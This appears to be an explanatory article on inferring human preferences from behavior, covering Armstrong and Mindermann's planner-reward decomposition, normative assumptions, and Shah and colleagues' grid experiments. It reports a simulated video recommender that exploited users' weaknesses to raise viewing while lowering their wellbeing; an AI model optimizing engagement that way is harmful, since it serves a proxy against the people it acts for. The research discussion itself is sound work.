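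Armstrong answers that choosing between theories with identical predictions matters more for preferences than for physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment can distinguish the two theories, but either will do for making predictions. In contrast, two reward functions that predict the same behavior can lead to very different outcomes if a machine maximizes them. In an example from a comment on the post, one observer concludes that a coffee drinker would rather not need coffee, while another concludes that people who avoid heroin are making a mistake, since they would want more if they tried it. Each conclusion fits the behavior, given a suitable planner. *preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that the reason for attributing preferences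 to people is to satisfy those preferences, not to predict what people will do.

A machine that can predict people perfectly may still serve them badly, as a simulation in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) shows. In the simulation, a system recommended one of 1,000 videos each day. Whether a user finished it depended on the user's preferences and on weaknesses such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. A system that knew both and maximized viewing got users to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average reward of −2.4. A system that chose the video users would most enjoy got them to finish only 46%, but gave them an average reward of about 3. The exact numbers depend on the formulas the researchers chose.

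These differences explain why choosing the wrong pair would be harmful, but not why simplicity would favor it. Armstrong's other answer is about length. A program given the intended pair can calculate how far each of the person's actions falls short of the best one. The intended pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program that outputs both the policy and this list of biases. Armstrong compares the pairs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two complex, unrelated pictures has to be larger than a file that unpacks into only one of them.

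The comparison assumes that the pictures are unrelated. A chess program that looks two moves ahead and counts the pieces is short, even though a table of its moves in every possible position would be astronomically long. A list of how bad each move is would also be astronomically long, but adding a few lines that calculate perfect play to the program would be enough to generate it. If a person's behavior comes from a planner and a reward in the same way, the list of biases adds almost nothing to the length of the program for that behavior. Armstrong accepts that a simple route from behavior to biases might exist, but takes the failure to find one as evidence against it. This evidence is weak, because nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behavior either.

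A commenter gave another reason to doubt that the intended pair is the shortest. Many pairs are probably about as long as the intended one, and if there are N of them, the chance that the intended one is the shortest is roughly 1/N. The reply was that this isn't a random draw, because a variant that adds an unnecessary twist to the true explanation will be longer than the original.

That objection works against the indifferent pair if that pair's program for π contains the intended pair. It doesn't work against pairs that divide the same mechanism differently. Suppose someone plans to save money but keeps buying sweets. We could treat the love of sweets as part of the reward, or the purchases as failures of self-control that belong in the planner. Neither explanation is made by adding something to the other. An observer would have to make many such decisions about a person, and a short program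 for that person's brain might not show how to make any of them. The reply also predicts that the simplest account of human behavior won't come already divided into a planner and a reward.

The outcome therefore depends on how many bits the intended pair and the indifferent pair each add to the shortest program for the person's behavior, and both numbers are tiny next to the length of that program. Suppose it takes 60 bits to turn the program into an indifferent pair. If the program already consists of the intended planner and reward, the intended pair is 2⁶⁰ times as likely as the indifferent one. But if the observer also has to settle 200 yes-or-no questions about what belongs to the reward, at one bit each, the indifferent pair is 2¹⁴⁰ times as likely. Nobody knows the real numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann have proved that simplicity doesn't guarantee the intended reward, but their stronger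 claim that it would favor a degenerate pair remains a conjecture. The need to divide the mechanism into a planner and a reward makes that claim plausible, and it would be a problem even if simplicity didn't favor a degenerate pair.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation of behavior could justify. They compare this need to David Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorems apply to people too, people must already share some normative assumptions.

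Gorman and Armstrong's examples of these assumptions include that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, that this is not a good thing, and that moral values matter more than tastes. Programmers may not notice that they are relying on these assumptions, which seem too obvious to mention, and this is part of the difficulty. Gorman and Armstrong think writing a full list is impractical, and expect developers to add assumptions by trial and error as they see what the system does.

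An observer must assume something about when to believe people before treating their words as evidence of what they want. Speech is also behavior, and a planner that ignores the reward can produce any sentence. This includes sentences that seem to report a bias, as when someone watching television says "I should be exercising."

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers whether a few labeled examples could be enough for a system to learn human preferences. A developer might label one case of anchoring as a bias and specify that people are at least weakly rational. In the optimistic scenario, this defines preferences well enough for the system to learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring, for instance, has almost the same form as a taste. The system would then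 do well on cases like its examples but make large errors elsewhere, and greater intelligence wouldn't help. In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, so a difference between the two could reveal a bias. The observer would still have to assume that what people approve of is closer than their actions to what they want.

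Another possibility is to look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house that loses only if Bob holds two tens. Bob is betting very confidently, but Alice calls, which keeps her in the hand, instead of folding.

A poker player who calls Bob's bet might want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation and both explain the call, but the programs behind them would differ. The program for winning money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The program for flattering Bob estimates that chance from his behavior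 and calls if it is below one half.

We can learn what Alice wants by reading the program only if we know what its parts mean. A variable named "chance of winning" might represent something else, and the parts of a human brain aren't labeled. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice we could also watch Alice in other situations, such as one in which she knew Bob's cards. But we would then be relying on assumptions about human behavior that go beyond what we observe.

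### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made the main later attempt to supply such assumptions, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that the algorithm could learn the demonstrator's biases from data. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This alone isn't enough, because a demonstrator who always minimizes −R behaves just like one who always maximizes R. So they also assumed either that the observer knows the true reward in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to rational. To build in near-rationality, they first trained the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

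They tested these methods on random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had nonzero rewards. The twelve simulated demonstrators included some that were shortsighted, some that were overconfident and some that gave in to nearby temptations. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning perfectly with the inferred reward, averaged over the twelve demonstrators.

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
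|---|---|
| Assume a perfectly rational demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a noisily rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start with a rational planner, then learn planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

Without the rational starting point, the method almost completely failed to infer useful rewards, but it predicted behavior better. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of a rational demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started with a rational planner. For a shortsighted demonstrator, the figures were 62.8% and 56.1%. Anyone choosing between the two versions by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one with useless rewards. A small penalty on the size of the network's weights, which is a mild preference for simple planners,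 didn't prevent the failure.

These results support Armstrong and Mindermann's view that a fairly weak assumption can make a large difference. However, the simulated demonstrators were close to rational in most cases, and all of them used the same planner in every grid. Shah and colleagues found that the neural network was a poor substitute for an exact planner. With a perfectly rational demonstrator, an exact planner raised the share of the maximum reward from about 87% to 98.1%. But it earned only 8.7% with a demonstrator who made random mistakes, so exact planning didn't help when the assumption about the demonstrator was wrong.

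Other proposals fix the planner and use simplicity only to choose the reward. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes how Orseau and colleagues combined a fixed model of behavior with a simplicity prior over goals to calculate the probability that a system is an agent with a goal and not just a device. The forum post *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* compares the length of an agent's behavior with the length of the simplest goal that makes this behavior optimal. It adds to each goal's length the bits needed to single out the agent's behavior from everything else the goal would permit. A goal of zero permits everything, so its total length is nearly that of a direct description of the behavior. The total is no shorter for a goal that copies the behavior. A machine that makes as many paperclips as possible would have complicated behavior and a short goal, while people would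 fall somewhere between the machine and a pocket calculator.

This comparison has a flaw if a program can do the planning, because "do whatever is best for this goal" is then a description of the behavior that is hardly longer than the description of the goal. To separate the paperclip machine from the calculator, the measure would also have to count the computing time that planning takes. The comparison also assumes that the agent is optimal for some goal, so a person's mistakes would count as part of what the person wants.

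Correctly modeling people's mistakes can even make their rewards easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that people's deviations from rationality carry extra information about their rewards, and that wrongly assuming rationality can be worse than learning nothing from the behavior. One of Shah and colleagues' demonstrators knows that it will give in to temptation, so it takes a long, dangerous route around a small reward to reach a large one. An observer who understands this bias can tell from the detour that the small reward is tempting, while one who assumes rationality might conclude that the demonstrator dislikes it.

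But knowing the bias exactly may not be enough. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider agents who discount the future as people seem to, giving disproportionate weight to the near term. They prove that even if the observer knows this, the agent's behavior generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the policy that would be best for the agent.
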